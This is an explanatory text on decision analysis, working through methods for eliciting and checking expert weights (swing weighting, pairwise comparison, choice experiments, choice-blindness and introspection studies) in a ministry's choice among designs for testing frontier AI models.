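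The analyst can find such cases by reusing the laddering question that kept independence on Expert 1's list. If two designs were equally good at finding danger, would she prefer the one with more access? If she says no, the analyst can move access into the notes that explain the scores.

Specialists make these mistakes too. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* describes a tool, built by a Harvard-led team, that scores AI policies on five goals. Each goal has its own rubric, a weighted list of features to look for. One expert the team interviewed objected that industrial policy was a means of reaching goals, unlike the other four, which were goals themselves, such as safety and civil rights. The team added "economic resilience" to the industrial policy label to make the goal clearer.

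Cybersecurity appears in two of the rubrics. It makes up 15% of the safety rubric, and two overlapping entries, on critical infrastructure and cyber defence, make up 35% of the national security rubric. Even the 20 policies that the team had selected as models of safety legislation scored slightly higher on average for national security (54.7) than for safety (53.3). The team defends the overlap as an accurate reflection of laws that serve several purposes. That is reasonable for a tool that describes policies and displays the five scores side by side, but a ranking that added the scores would count a single cybersecurity clause twice.

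### What a language model can do

A language model can suggest codes from a first batch of comments or apply a finished codebook to hundreds more, but people should still decide which codes become criteria. In *From Prompts to Preferences*, Brauner (2026) presents survey software in which a language model can propose the features that respondents will compare, but insists that researchers ground those proposals in theory and knowledge of the field.

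Models given the same instructions can score the same text very differently. The Harvard-led team had six commercial models score policies from 0 to 100 on every entry in its rubrics. For national security, Gemini 3 Pro gave the AI provisions of an American defence bill 71.3, while DeepSeek-V3.2 gave them 38.75. DeepSeek also gave them zero for antitrust and for civil rights. The team's own text-matching system produced much more even scores, from 49 for antitrust to 60 for national security, and the team concludes that commercial models concentrate on a policy's main theme. But its system measures only whether a topic is present, and the team concedes that such systems tend to push scores towards the middle, so the comparison can't show which scores were right.

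A model that codes comments may have the same tendency. Given "They don't work for the company, and they'd know where to look," it might record "independence" and miss "finding danger," the criterion that matters more to Expert 1. To check, a person can code a random sample of comments without seeing the model's labels, and the analyst can calculate kappa for each code. Comparing two runs of one model would be a poor substitute, because both may make the same mistake. Reading some of the comments to which the model assigned no codes is also worthwhile.

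### Direct rating and swing weighting

The quickest way to get weights is to ask each expert, "How important is each criterion, from 0 to 10?" Expert 1 might answer 10 for finding danger, 8 for independence and 7 for speed. Dividing each score by the total of 25 gives weights of 0.40, 0.32 and 0.28.

Expert 1 gave these answers in less than a minute, but it isn't clear what they mean. How much speed matters depends on whether one design takes a day or a year longer than another. The question didn't mention the designs, so she had no reason to consider how much they differ, and she would presumably have given the same three numbers for any other set of designs.

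*Swing weighting* supplies the missing information. The analyst asks Expert 1 to imagine a design that combines the worst features of all three. It finds no more than the outside audit, its testers are as dependent on the company as the company's own employees, and it takes 12 weeks to produce a result. The analyst then asks which one feature she would improve if she could raise it to the best level among the three designs.

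Expert 1 chooses finding danger, so the analyst gives that move 100 points and asks how much the other moves are worth by comparison. Replacing employees with an independent firm is worth 60 points to Expert 1, and cutting the wait from 12 weeks to 2 is worth 40. Dividing each score by the total of 200 gives the weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 from the original example. British government guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, describes swing weighting as the critical element of the approach, because it accounts for both the importance of each criterion and the gap between the best and worst options on it.

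The analyst can check the points by turning them back into a choice. She might ask Expert 1, "If the company's employees and the embedded evaluators were equally good at finding danger, would you wait ten more weeks to have the embedded evaluators?" By Expert 1's points this is nearly a tie, since waiting would gain 21 points on independence and lose 20 on speed. If Expert 1 finds the question easy, the points probably don't describe her preferences, and the analyst should review them with her.

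### When the options move closer together

Suppose the embedded evaluators could report in 4 weeks and the auditors in just under 3, while the developer's own testing still takes 2. The gap between the slowest and the fastest design would shrink from 10 weeks to 2. If every week matters equally to Expert 1, her 40 points for 10 weeks come to 4 points a week, so the new gap is worth only 8 points.

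The other points stay at 100 and 60, so the new total is 168. Her weights become 0.595 for finding danger, 0.357 for independence and 0.048 for speed. The first two weights have risen, although her views on danger and independence haven't changed. Her rate of exchange, the amount of independence or safety she would give up to save a week, has stayed constant.

Most people don't adjust their weights nearly this much. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993), von Nitzsch and Weber tested two methods and found that weights changed less than the theory requires under both. On an index where 1 is the full adjustment and 0 is none, their results averaged 0.34 and ranged from 0.17 to 0.75. In *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995), Fischer compared direct ratings, swing weights, and weights that people gave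 by trading one criterion off against another. The direct ratings did not respond to the range. Fischer's results ranged from 0.12 to 0.78 on the same index.

This error can change the ministry's decision. Suppose an expert gives 100 points to speed, 60 to finding danger and 40 to independence. With the original 10-week gap, her totals are 68 for the developer's own testing, 50 for the audit and 44 for embedded evaluators. When the gap shrinks, she should cut speed to 20 points, which would put embedded evaluators first with a total of 73, ahead of the developer's own testing with 47 and the audit with 43. If she makes only a third of that cut, to about 73 points, the developer's own testing still comes first with a total of 63.

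In *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978) offer a more charitable explanation for people's reluctance to adjust. They concluded from two experiments that people already have a plausible range in mind when they judge importance, so they see little reason to revise their answers when someone artificially changes the options. An AI expert might likewise rate the importance of speed while picturing the usual differences between tests. But the ministry doesn't know which range she pictured, and its scores from 0 to 100 are based on the actual range. Von Nitzsch and Weber also found that weights for a range people had in mind were no better than weights for ranges they had been given.

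The ministry should therefore state the actual range in every question about weights (for example, "from 12 weeks to 2" rather than "speed"), and ask again whenever a design is added, removed or changed.

### Splitting one criterion into several

Experts can also give a criterion too much weight because it takes up more of the list. Experimenters have reported since the 1980s that people tend to give a criterion more total weight when it is split into several items. Someone with no strong views might spread her weight evenly. If the list had three criteria, she would give independence a third of the weight. If the analyst replaced independence with three items, covering who pays the testers, who controls their access and who controls publication, she would give it three-fifths.

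Expert 1 has firmer views, but she might still give each of the three items 40 points, although she gave independence as a whole only 60 before. Independence would then have 120 points out of 260, and its weight would rise from 0.3 to 0.46. If each design scores the same on the three items as it did on independence as a whole, embedded evaluators stay at 71 points, but the audit and the developer's own testing swap places because of how the analyst laid out the form. The audit rises from 42 to 55, and the developer's own testing falls from 50 to 38.

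An industrial policy expert had a related worry about the Harvard-led team's rubrics. The expert thought a rubric with many entries could reward policies for intervening too much, because several provisions in one policy might work against each other.

To guard against splitting, the analyst can have the expert weigh the whole criterion first and then divide that weight among its parts. If Expert 1 gives independence 60 points, she might assign 30 to publication, 20 to pay and 10 to access. The analyst can also ask her to weigh the parts without first weighing the whole, and then show her both totals. A large gap doesn't establish which total is wrong. Expert 1 may not have thought about publication until she saw it written down, and independence may deserve more than 60 points.

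### Pairwise comparison

Some people find it easier to compare two criteria at a time. In the *analytic hierarchy process*, associated with the mathematician Thomas Saaty, an expert says how many times as important one criterion is as another. *LLM-Assisted AHP for Explainable Cyber Range Evaluation* (Kampourakis, Kavallieratos and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to cybersecurity training platforms and describes its scale. A 1 means the two criteria are equally important, 3 means one is moderately more important, 5 strongly, 7 very strongly and 9 extremely, with even numbers for judgments in between. If an expert rates finding danger 2 against independence, then independence is ½ against finding danger.

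Suppose Expert 1 answers in a hurry. She says that finding danger is twice as important as independence, that independence is twice as important as speed, and that speed is as important as finding danger. Her first two answers imply that finding danger is four times as important as speed, which contradicts her third. The table shows how important each row's criterion is relative to each column's.

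| | Finding danger | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding danger | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Independence | ½ | 1 | 2 |
| Speed | 1 | ½ | 1 |

To get weights for three criteria, the analyst can multiply the numbers in each row and take the cube root. The results are 1.26, 1 and 0.79, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.413, 0.327 and 0.260.

The *consistency ratio* measures how badly the answers conflict. The analyst first multiplies each number in the top row by the weight for its column and adds up the results: (1 × 0.413) + (2 × 0.327) + (1 × 0.260) = 1.33. Dividing this by the weight for the row, 0.413, gives about 3.22. The other two rows give the same figure, which mathematicians call the principal eigenvalue of the table. With perfectly consistent answers it would equal the number of criteria, 3. The *consistency index* is the excess divided by the number of criteria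 minus one:

(3.22 − 3) / (3 − 1) ≈ 0.11

The analyst then divides the index by the average index for randomly filled tables, usually put at 0.58 for three criteria. This gives a ratio of about 0.19, well above the usual limit of 0.10.

The limit allows some inconsistency because even a perfectly consistent expert has to round her answers. Expert 1's swing weights imply that finding danger is 1.67 times as important as independence, independence is 1.5 times as important as speed, and finding danger is 2.5 times as important as speed. If she had rounded all three answers to 2, the ratio would have been about 0.05.

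The analyst can tell from a ratio of 0.19 that the three answers are inconsistent, but not which one to correct. Expert 1 could make them consistent by changing any one of the three, and each change would produce a different winner.

| Answer that Expert 1 corrects | Weights for danger, independence and speed | Developer's own testing | Outside audit | Embedded outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
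| Danger is 4 times speed, not equal to it | 0.57, 0.29, 0.14 | 49 | 37 | 77 |
| Independence is half of speed, not double | 0.40, 0.20, 0.40 | 64 | 44 | 54 |
| Danger is half of independence, not double | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 40 | 65 | 60 |

The uncorrected weights would have put embedded evaluators first with 64 points, and software could have produced that ranking without a warning. The analyst should instead show Expert 1 her three answers side by side and let her decide which one she didn't mean.

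A low consistency ratio doesn't prove that the weights are good either, since someone can be consistently wrong. Kampourakis and colleagues had ChatGPT simulate a panel of four experts instead of convening real ones, compare ten criteria in pairs (45 comparisons), and verify that the ratio was below 0.10. A model instructed to produce consistent answers may well do so, but its consistency isn't evidence of how real engineers would weigh the criteria.

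The usual wording, "How much more important is danger than speed?", also has the same fault as direct rating, because it leaves out the range of each criterion. The analyst can fix this by asking the expert to compare the moves from worst to best on each criterion, as in swing weighting.

### Inferring weights from choices

In a *choice experiment*, respondents choose between described options whose features vary, and researchers infer the weights from those choices instead of asking for them directly. The ministry might offer its experts one design that catches nine out of ten planted faults and takes 12 weeks, and another that catches six out of ten and takes 2 weeks. After enough choices like this, an analyst can estimate how many weeks of delay the experts would accept for a better chance of finding danger.

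Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows how the method works, although its respondents were ordinary citizens, not experts. The survey, conducted in December 2025, covered 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare, and chose the proposal they preferred from each pair. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether governments or technology firms would develop them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally.

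A computer assigned the features at random, so proposals that put safety first were on average the same in other respects as those that put innovation first. People chose the safety-first proposals roughly 56% of the time and the innovation-first ones 44%, and this difference of 12.5 percentage points must have been due to the priority on safety. Proposals from technology firms were 2.9 points less likely to win than those from governments, and international proposals were 2.9 points more likely to win than national ones.

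Dividing each effect by the sum of the effects gives weights of about 0.68 for the aim, 0.16 for who develops the rules and 0.16 for their reach. Like any weights, these depend on the range of outcomes being compared. The proposals didn't specify how much safety or innovation people would get, so the 0.68 applies to a difference that respondents had to imagine. The number of levels can also affect the weights. In one marketing experiment, adding two intermediate levels within a feature's range changed its estimated importance about as much as tripling the range did.

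Lundgren and Tallberg also tested whether the effects add up, as the additive rule assumes, and found that they mostly did. In one version of the analysis, safety had slightly more appeal when governments were in charge, but this extra effect was small compared with the main one.

People don't always choose carefully. Only 61% of respondents passed a demanding attention check, though excluding those who failed barely changed the results. Respondents also picked the first proposal in a pair 55.8% of the time, so being listed first helped a proposal almost as much as prioritizing safety did. In a sample of 14,239, random assignment keeps this preference for the first option from distorting the weights. With a dozen experts, chance could easily put more of the safer designs first and inflate the weight on safety.

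The main obstacle to using the method with experts is that there are too few of them. Brauner's software estimates sample sizes with a rule of thumb from the market researcher Bryan Orme, which multiplies 500 by the largest number of levels in any feature, then divides by the number of choices per person times the number of options in each choice. For the citizens' survey, this gives 500 × 2 / (9 × 2), or about 56 people. Few ministries can find 56 people who know how to test a frontier model. The software also allows no more than six features, because respondents tire quickly beyond that, and Brauner warns that people facing a table of features may look at only one or two.

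An average over many people may also describe few of them. In the experiment by Carroll and colleagues, the largest of four groups (47% of participants) showed no preference for any ethical principle except responsibility. Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents with high education, high income and professional jobs cared less about safety (by 8.5 points) and preferred governments to firms more strongly (by 8.6 points) than those with none of the three. These respondents weren't AI experts, but the difference is a good reason not to use the public's weights for an expert panel.

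Inferring weights is useful when an expert can spare the time. Von Nitzsch and Weber found that people adjusted better to a change in a criterion's range when the researchers derived the weights by regression than when they asked for ratios directly. Inferred weights can also be used to check the weights an expert states.

### When weights feel too abstract

All of these methods except the choice experiment assume that experts can put numbers on criteria when asked. For the Harvard-led policy instrument, the team showed draft rubrics to 24 experts in interviews of about half an hour each. The experts said the weights felt "too abstract to critique numerically". The team then stopped pressing for numbers and instead asked whether each entry made sense, noting where an expert would have set different priorities.

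The team set the final weights by combining the experts' comments with its own judgement and a measure of how much space each subject takes up in 91 model policies. In the policies on safety, cybersecurity took up slightly more space than risk assessment and testing (about 16% against 14%), but the safety rubric gives risk assessment and testing a weight of 25% and cybersecurity 15%. Incident reporting ranked only ninth out of ten subjects by space, but it also has a weight of 15% because experts strongly supported it. The team describes these weights as judgement calls, but a reader who sees "25%" in a framework that drew on 24 experts could easily assume that the experts chose the number.

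The interviews don't show that experts are unable to give weights, because nobody asked these 24 to compare actual options. "Should testing be 25% or 20% of safety?" is hard for anyone to answer, since it gives them nothing to picture and they can't tell what would change if they said 20. An expert who can't answer it may still have a clear view on whether she would wait ten more weeks for outside testers. The ministry should therefore begin by asking experts about switching from one of its real designs to another, and calculate the percentages itself from their answers.

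The ministry may not need exact weights. Suppose Expert 1 will say only that the move on finding danger matters most to her, then independence, then speed. Three extreme sets of weights fit that order. If finding danger has all the weight, embedded evaluators score 100, the developer's own testing 60 and the audit 0. If finding danger and independence share the weight equally, the totals are 85, 30 and 50. If all three criteria have equal weights, they are 57, 53 and 53. Every other set of weights in that order is a blend of these three, so embedded evaluators come first whatever her exact weights are. The order doesn't settle second place, so the ministry has a good reason to ask her for more precise weights if it needs to know which option comes second.

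When numbers matter, the analyst can show Expert 1 the ranking that her weights produce and ask whether it looks right. This makes the weights less abstract, but it also lets her adjust them until her favourite design wins. The analyst should record her initial weights before showing her any totals, and ask her to explain each change.

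## Checking stated criteria against choices

Expert 1's weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 come entirely from what she told the analyst. If they describe how she really chooses, the ministry can predict her view of a new design. Otherwise, it may reject a design she would have supported, for a reason that never mattered to her. Psychologists have argued for half a century about how well people know their own reasons, and their experiments suggest ways to check.

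### When people don't know what influenced them

The main source of doubt about stated criteria is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In one of its studies, 52 passers-by in a shop looked at four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked directly whether it had mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

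In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which hinted at answers to later questions. Students who had learned "ocean–moon", for example, were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. The hints doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. The students remembered nearly all the word pairs but almost never mentioned them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

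Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people asked for their reasons usually infer a plausible cause, much as a stranger would, rather than looking inward. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this idea in a setting closer to an expert panel. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five facts, including the applicant's academic record, her looks and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers judged the applicant in four respects and said how much each fact had influenced each judgement. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how much such facts would matter.

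The table gives correlations, where 1 means that two sets of figures rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Judgement of the applicant | Readers' reports and the facts' real effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers knew what had shaped their view of the applicant's intelligence, but outsiders guessed it just as well. The readers were wrong about what had shaped their other three judgements, and the outsiders made the same mistakes. An AI expert who says she prefers external testers for their independence may likewise be repeating what people in her field regard as a good reason. It could still be her reason, but her saying so would be weak evidence that it is.

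These studies have limits, some of which Nisbett and Wilson admit. They chose situations where they expected people to be wrong. A shopper may have denied the effect of position because it sounded silly. A student who named Tide because her mother used it may have been giving a real cause, if not the only one. Each correlation in the table is based on averages for just five facts, so it can't show how well any one reader understood her own thinking. Critics later reanalysed the job applicant data and argued that the readers did have some access to their own thinking.

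The position effect is still worth guarding against. In the seven-country survey of citizens, people also favoured whichever proposal came first, though few would have given the order as a reason for their choice. An analyst can vary the order of the designs between experts, which takes no extra effort.

### Reasons for choices nobody made

People can also explain choices they never made. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. Three times per person, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

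Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and at most 26% including those they mentioned afterwards. On average, their reasons for the swapped photographs were as detailed, emotional and confident as their reasons for real choices. Some people praised a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Others described the face they had originally chosen, so their answers sometimes still reflected the real reason. Johansson and colleagues call the failure to notice *choice blindness*.

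The same thing can happen with moral and political opinions, which people are more likely to have considered than their preferences among strangers' faces. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) used a trick questionnaire that reversed people's answers to moral questions. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just said. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered people's answers on the issues that divided the two main coalitions during a Swedish general election, and people detected no more than 22% of the changes (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*).

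Detection rates vary with the setting. *Depolarizing American voters* (2020) reports that people corrected 12% of the altered answers in an experiment using paper forms and 41% in one using computers. The researchers suggest that people are less likely to expect altered answers on paper because they are used to computer errors. In an Argentine study, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017), participants in the first experiment detected 40% of 131 altered answers. Those who noticed assumed that the mistake was their own, and nobody who had named a presidential candidate switched to another.

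The Argentine result fits a recent challenge to the idea of choice blindness. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) argues that many participants notice the swap but don't report it. If that is right, people know their own choices better than the early experiments suggested. Analysts still have a problem, though, because an expert who notices that something is wrong may blame herself and politely explain the answer in front of her, giving a convincing reason for a view she doesn't hold.

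The analyst should check that an expert's answers were recorded correctly before asking her to explain them. An AI expert might not notice that a clerk had miscopied her answer to the fortieth question, though she would surely notice if a form had her opposing audits she has defended in print. If an answer looks odd, it is better to have her choose again without seeing her first answer than to ask, "Why did you choose this?"

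### Stated weights against inferred weights

Choosing between faces or stockings doesn't involve deliberately weighing criteria, which is what the ministry has asked Expert 1 to do. A more direct test is to infer a person's weights from her judgements, much as in a choice experiment, and compare them with the weights she states.

Investment decisions were an early subject of this research. Slovic (1968), in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, had two stockbrokers rate the growth potential of shares described by 11 factors. Both brokers often let one factor change how they interpreted another, which a simple weighted sum can't capture. Slovic, Fleissner and Bauman continued this work in *Analyzing the Use of Information in Investment Decision Making* (1972), but asked readers to treat their experiment as an illustration of the method because the sample of people and cases was limited. The experiment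 is therefore weak evidence about how well experts in general understand their own judgments.

Nisbett and Wilson discuss a 1971 review of such studies, most of which tested stockbrokers or clinical psychologists. The reviewers concluded that every study that allowed a comparison had found serious discrepancies between stated and actual weights. Nisbett and Wilson were more surprised that nearly all the studies had found at least some agreement, because they had seen so little of it elsewhere. They attribute the agreement to formal rules for weighing the evidence, which these professionals had learned and could recite.

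The best recent evidence is much more favorable to self-knowledge. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between two rental homes or two films, each described by nine attributes. Participants then stated how much weight they had given each attribute and whether they had used any of three common shortcuts. The researchers also inferred the weights and the use of shortcuts from the choices.

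| | Homes, first study | Homes, second study | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between stated and inferred weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used only one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Participants who reported their whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

Morris and colleagues then paid other people to study a participant's choices and work out the weights. These observers did clearly worse than the participants, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. This is evidence against the idea that people only guess at their own reasons as a stranger would. The result also surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the home rental study to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Senior academics were the most pessimistic, at 0.32.

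According to Morris and colleagues, the older studies found less self-knowledge partly because researchers assumed everyone adds up all the attributes. In Morris's own study, only 40% of participants did. The rest simplified, for instance by looking only at the attribute they cared about most. If an analyst fits a weighted sum to the choices of someone who doesn't use one, the inferred weights will be wrong, and the person will seem not to know her own criteria. *Classifying strategy use in multiattribute subjective choice* (2026) addresses this problem in political choice experiments by inferring each person's strategy along with her weights.

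This matters for the ministry because the additive rule is also a weighted sum. Morris's participants were better at saying what mattered to them than at saying how they had combined those factors. An analyst should therefore ask Expert 1 directly whether she compared the designs on every criterion or stopped once one was clearly better at finding danger.

A correlation can also make a mismatch look more or less serious than it is. In a study of parents choosing schools, *Parental rights or parental wrongs* (2024), inferred weights correlated only about 0.39 with parents' ratings of importance. When the researchers replaced the inferred weights with weights the parents had stated, the predicted choice changed in 464 of 2,828 cases, or 16%. They consider that too many, and for a family in one of those cases it would be. But a ministry that used the stated weights would still have predicted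 the same choice in the other 84%, and the share of changed choices is more useful to it than the correlation.

### Are AI experts more like mechanics or like shoppers?

Experts may not know the reasons for their own judgements. Nisbett and Wilson expect people to report their reasons accurately in professions that have rules for which facts should lead to which judgements, and where people who depart from those rules are regularly corrected, such as car repair and university admissions. AI governance has few rules of that kind. Nobody has taught Expert 1 how many weeks of delay a given gain in independence is worth, and nobody will tell her whether her answer is right.

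She has an advantage over the people in the stocking study, because the ministry can show her the designs in a table, with the criteria spelled out, and ask about her weights straight afterwards. Morris's participants worked under much the same conditions, and the researchers had told them at the start to pay attention to how they chose. Morris's results probably carry over reasonably well to an expert comparing three described designs.

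They carry over less well to a general opinion that she formed years ago. Nisbett and Wilson expect explanations to become more stereotyped over time, because people forget what influenced them and substitute what sounds likely. An expert who came to favour outside audits in 2023 may have defended them at a dozen conferences since. When someone asks for her reasons, she may well recall the arguments she made in those talks instead of what first persuaded her.

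In the surveys of AI experts described earlier, researchers collected ratings, choices and comments, but did not test whether an expert's stated weights predicted her later choices.

Psychologists who defend verbal reports argue that people can report fairly reliably what is passing through their minds while they work on a task. People are much less reliable when asked afterwards why they did something, especially if the question concerns something they never consciously considered. So the analyst might have Expert 1 think aloud as she compares the designs, prompting her only to keep talking. If she mentions speed only after the analyst asks about it, the analyst should note that.

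People may recognise their own criteria better than they can describe them. Around 1990 the psychologists Reilly and Doherty asked people who had made a series of judgements to pick out their own pattern of weights from a set that included other people's. Many could do it, although people asked to state their weights themselves had usually shown poor insight in earlier research. The ministry could similarly show Expert 1 several sets of weights, each with the ranking it implies, and ask which is hers, without marking the set she gave earlier.

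### Why another question can give another order

Even an expert with perfect self-knowledge could give weights that don't match her choices. The psychologist Amos Tversky described a large body of evidence that asking about preferences in ways that should be equivalent produces systematically different answers. Under classical theory, this shouldn't happen, because a person already has a ranking and any fair question will reveal it.

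One cause is the *prominence effect*, which Tversky reported with Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic in 1988. One of their problems compared two road safety programmes. The first would keep casualties to 500 a year and cost $55 million, and the second would keep them to 570 and cost $12 million. About two-thirds of those asked to choose picked the first. Other people saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the figure that would make the programmes equally good, a task called *matching*. Fewer than one in ten gave a figure that implied a preference for the first programme.

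Most people consider lives more important than money, so when they choose between programmes they have a simple and respectable reason to take the one that saves more lives. In matching, they have to think about how much money a life saved is worth, so they give cost more weight.

Swing weighting resembles matching, because the expert says how much one improvement is worth compared with another. Suppose an expert says that catching nine planted faults out of ten instead of six is worth eight more weeks of waiting. The design that catches nine takes ten weeks longer than the one that catches six, so her answer implies that she would choose the faster design. But when she has to choose, she takes the slower one, because she can't see herself defending the faster one after an accident. Both answers may be sincere. Experts' choices may therefore favour finding danger more than their stated weights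 do.

Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct their preferences while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind, rather than recalling them. This might also partly explain why some measures changed rank between the single ratings and the choices of ten in the 2024 survey of 76 experts. Constructed preferences still aren't arbitrary. Hardly anyone will favour a design that is worse in every respect, however the analyst words the question, and a lead of 29 points is much less likely to depend on the wording than a lead of 3.

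It is better to show the expert both answers, explain that they conflict, and let her decide, since the ministry can't always ask which one shows what she "really" thinks. If the ministry is about to pick one design from a list, her choices are probably the better guide. If it is negotiating how many extra weeks to allow for better access, it needs to know how many weeks she thinks that access is worth.

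### Does giving reasons spoil the judgement?

Asking for reasons could also make the answers worse. In 1991 Timothy Wilson, of the stocking study, and Jonathan Schooler had students taste five strawberry jams. Students who only rated the jams agreed fairly well with trained tasters, with an average correlation of about 0.55. Students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam barely agreed with the tasters (0.11). The researchers proposed that people focused on reasons that were easy to put into words and then adjusted their ratings to fit.

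This is a real concern for anyone who asks experts for their reasons on a form, because an expert can write "independence" more easily than she can describe a hunch that a particular kind of audit tends to miss things. But the jam result matters most where the first impression is good, and most people have had plenty of practice at tasting jam. According to Kahneman and Klein, whether professional intuition deserves trust depends on whether the environment is predictable and whether the person has had the chance to learn its regularities. Embedded evaluators are so new that experts have had little chance to watch such arrangements succeed or fail, so there is no strong reason to avoid asking a few hard questions about their first impressions.

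A ministry also has to justify its decision to people who don't share its experts' intuitions. The sensible compromise is to have each expert rank the designs, give reasons, and then rank them again. If the two rankings differ, the analyst should keep both and ask what changed.

### Predicting choices the analyst has held back

The most practical way to check Expert 1's weights is to use them to predict choices that weren't used to derive the weights. The analyst records the weights, writes a dozen pairs of designs and works out which design Expert 1 should choose from each pair. She puts the predictions away before Expert 1 sees the pairs.

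The pairs have to be able to prove the weights wrong. If one design is better on everything, any set of weights will predict the answer. It is more useful to include pairs on which rival accounts of Expert 1 disagree. For example:

| | Finding danger | Independence | Speed | Total with Expert 1's weights | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | 90 | 10 | 20 | 52 | 40 |
| Design B | 20 | 60 | 70 | 42 | 50 |

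If Expert 1 chooses Design A, she probably doesn't weight the three criteria equally, and she isn't deciding on independence alone. She should see the designs described by faults found, terms of employment and number of weeks, because scores like these would mean little to her.

Someone flipping a coin would match about six of the twelve predictions, and ten or more only about 2% of the time. Nisbett and Wilson thought researchers should make a tougher comparison and check whether a stockbroker's stated weights predict his judgements any better than his guess about a colleague's weights would. The ministry could have another panel member guess Expert 1's weights. If the guess predicts her choices as well as her own account does, she has shown no special insight into her own mind. The ministry can still use her weights because it only needs good predictions.

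The analyst should look at the size of each miss as well as the number of misses. A wrong prediction means very little if the weights separated the two designs by 2 points, but it needs explaining if they separated them by 20.

Some misses will come from careless answers, so the analyst should repeat a few pairs a week or two later, with the designs in the opposite order. Suppose Expert 1 has a settled preference in every pair but slips on one answer in ten. Her first and second answers will agree only 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and even perfect weights would predict only 90% of her answers. Three or four repeated pairs are too few to measure one expert's error rate, but the repeats from a whole panel will give a rough idea of how accurately any weights could predict the answers.

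Finally, the analyst asks Expert 1 about the pairs where her choices contradicted the predictions. Given the choice blindness experiments, the analyst should treat the expert's first explanation as a suggestion rather than proof, and can test it with another choice.

### When Expert 1 chooses the developer's own testing

Suppose eleven of the twelve predictions are right. Those eleven are for pairs of invented designs described only by the three criteria. The twelfth is for a choice between the developer's own testing and embedded evaluators, with a full page on how each would work. Expert 1 chooses the developer's own testing, even though her weights put embedded evaluators 21 points ahead and she has always ranked them first.

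The prominence effect can't explain her choice, because it would have pushed her towards the design that is best at finding danger, which she turned down. At least five explanations remain, and the analyst can start with the ones that are easiest to check.

*She misread an option.* The analyst asks her to describe both designs in her own words. If she thought the embedded evaluators would be on the company's payroll and need its permission to publish, she might have scored them 0 on independence. Their total would then fall from 71 to 50, the same as the developer's own testing.

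Expert 1 may have ticked the wrong box. To check, the analyst repeats the question with the designs in the other order. If she now picks embedded evaluators and is surprised by her first answer, the mismatch probably needs no further explanation.

*She misstated a weight.* Of the three criteria, the developer's own testing wins only on speed. Speed could explain her choice only if cutting the wait from 12 weeks to 2 were worth more than 82 points to her, but she said it was worth 40. A value of 82 would give speed a weight of about 0.34. With a weight that high, she would have been nearly indifferent between Designs A and B, and would probably have picked the faster design in some of the other pairs. This explanation looks unlikely because her original weights predicted her choices in all eleven.

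*She has an interest she hasn't disclosed.* Perhaps she advises the developer and would lose work if outsiders took over the testing. The analyst can ask every panel member about interests again and give Expert 1 the same choice with a different developer. If her answer changes, the interest may be the cause, but she may also know that this developer's testers are unusually good, so the analyst should ask her before drawing a conclusion. If the interest is the cause, it shouldn't become a fourth criterion, because the ministry has no reason to give weight to her fees.

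*A criterion is missing.* The analyst asks, "What does the developer's own testing offer that embedded evaluators don't?" Expert 1 says that outsiders would leave knowing how to get past safeguards that the company hasn't yet fixed. She had not thought of this until she read the full description. She had told an interviewer earlier that trade secrets didn't affect her ranking, but her worry now is about attackers, not competitors.

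Call this criterion *confidentiality*, and suppose that the developer's own testing scores 100 on it, the audit 80 and embedded evaluators 0. If confidentiality has a weight of c, the other three weights shrink in proportion, so that together they make up 1 − c. The totals become:

- Developer's own testing: 50 × (1 − c) + 100 × c = 50 + 50c
- Outside audit: 42 × (1 − c) + 80 × c = 42 + 38c
- Embedded outside evaluators: 71 × (1 − c) + 0 × c = 71 − 71c

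The developer's own testing scores higher than embedded evaluators when 50 + 50c is greater than 71 − 71c, so c must be above 21/121, or about 0.17. That is just over 42 points on the swing-weighting scale, where finding danger has 100. Expert 1 would therefore have to care slightly more about keeping dangerous details inside the company than about getting a result ten weeks sooner, which is easy to believe.

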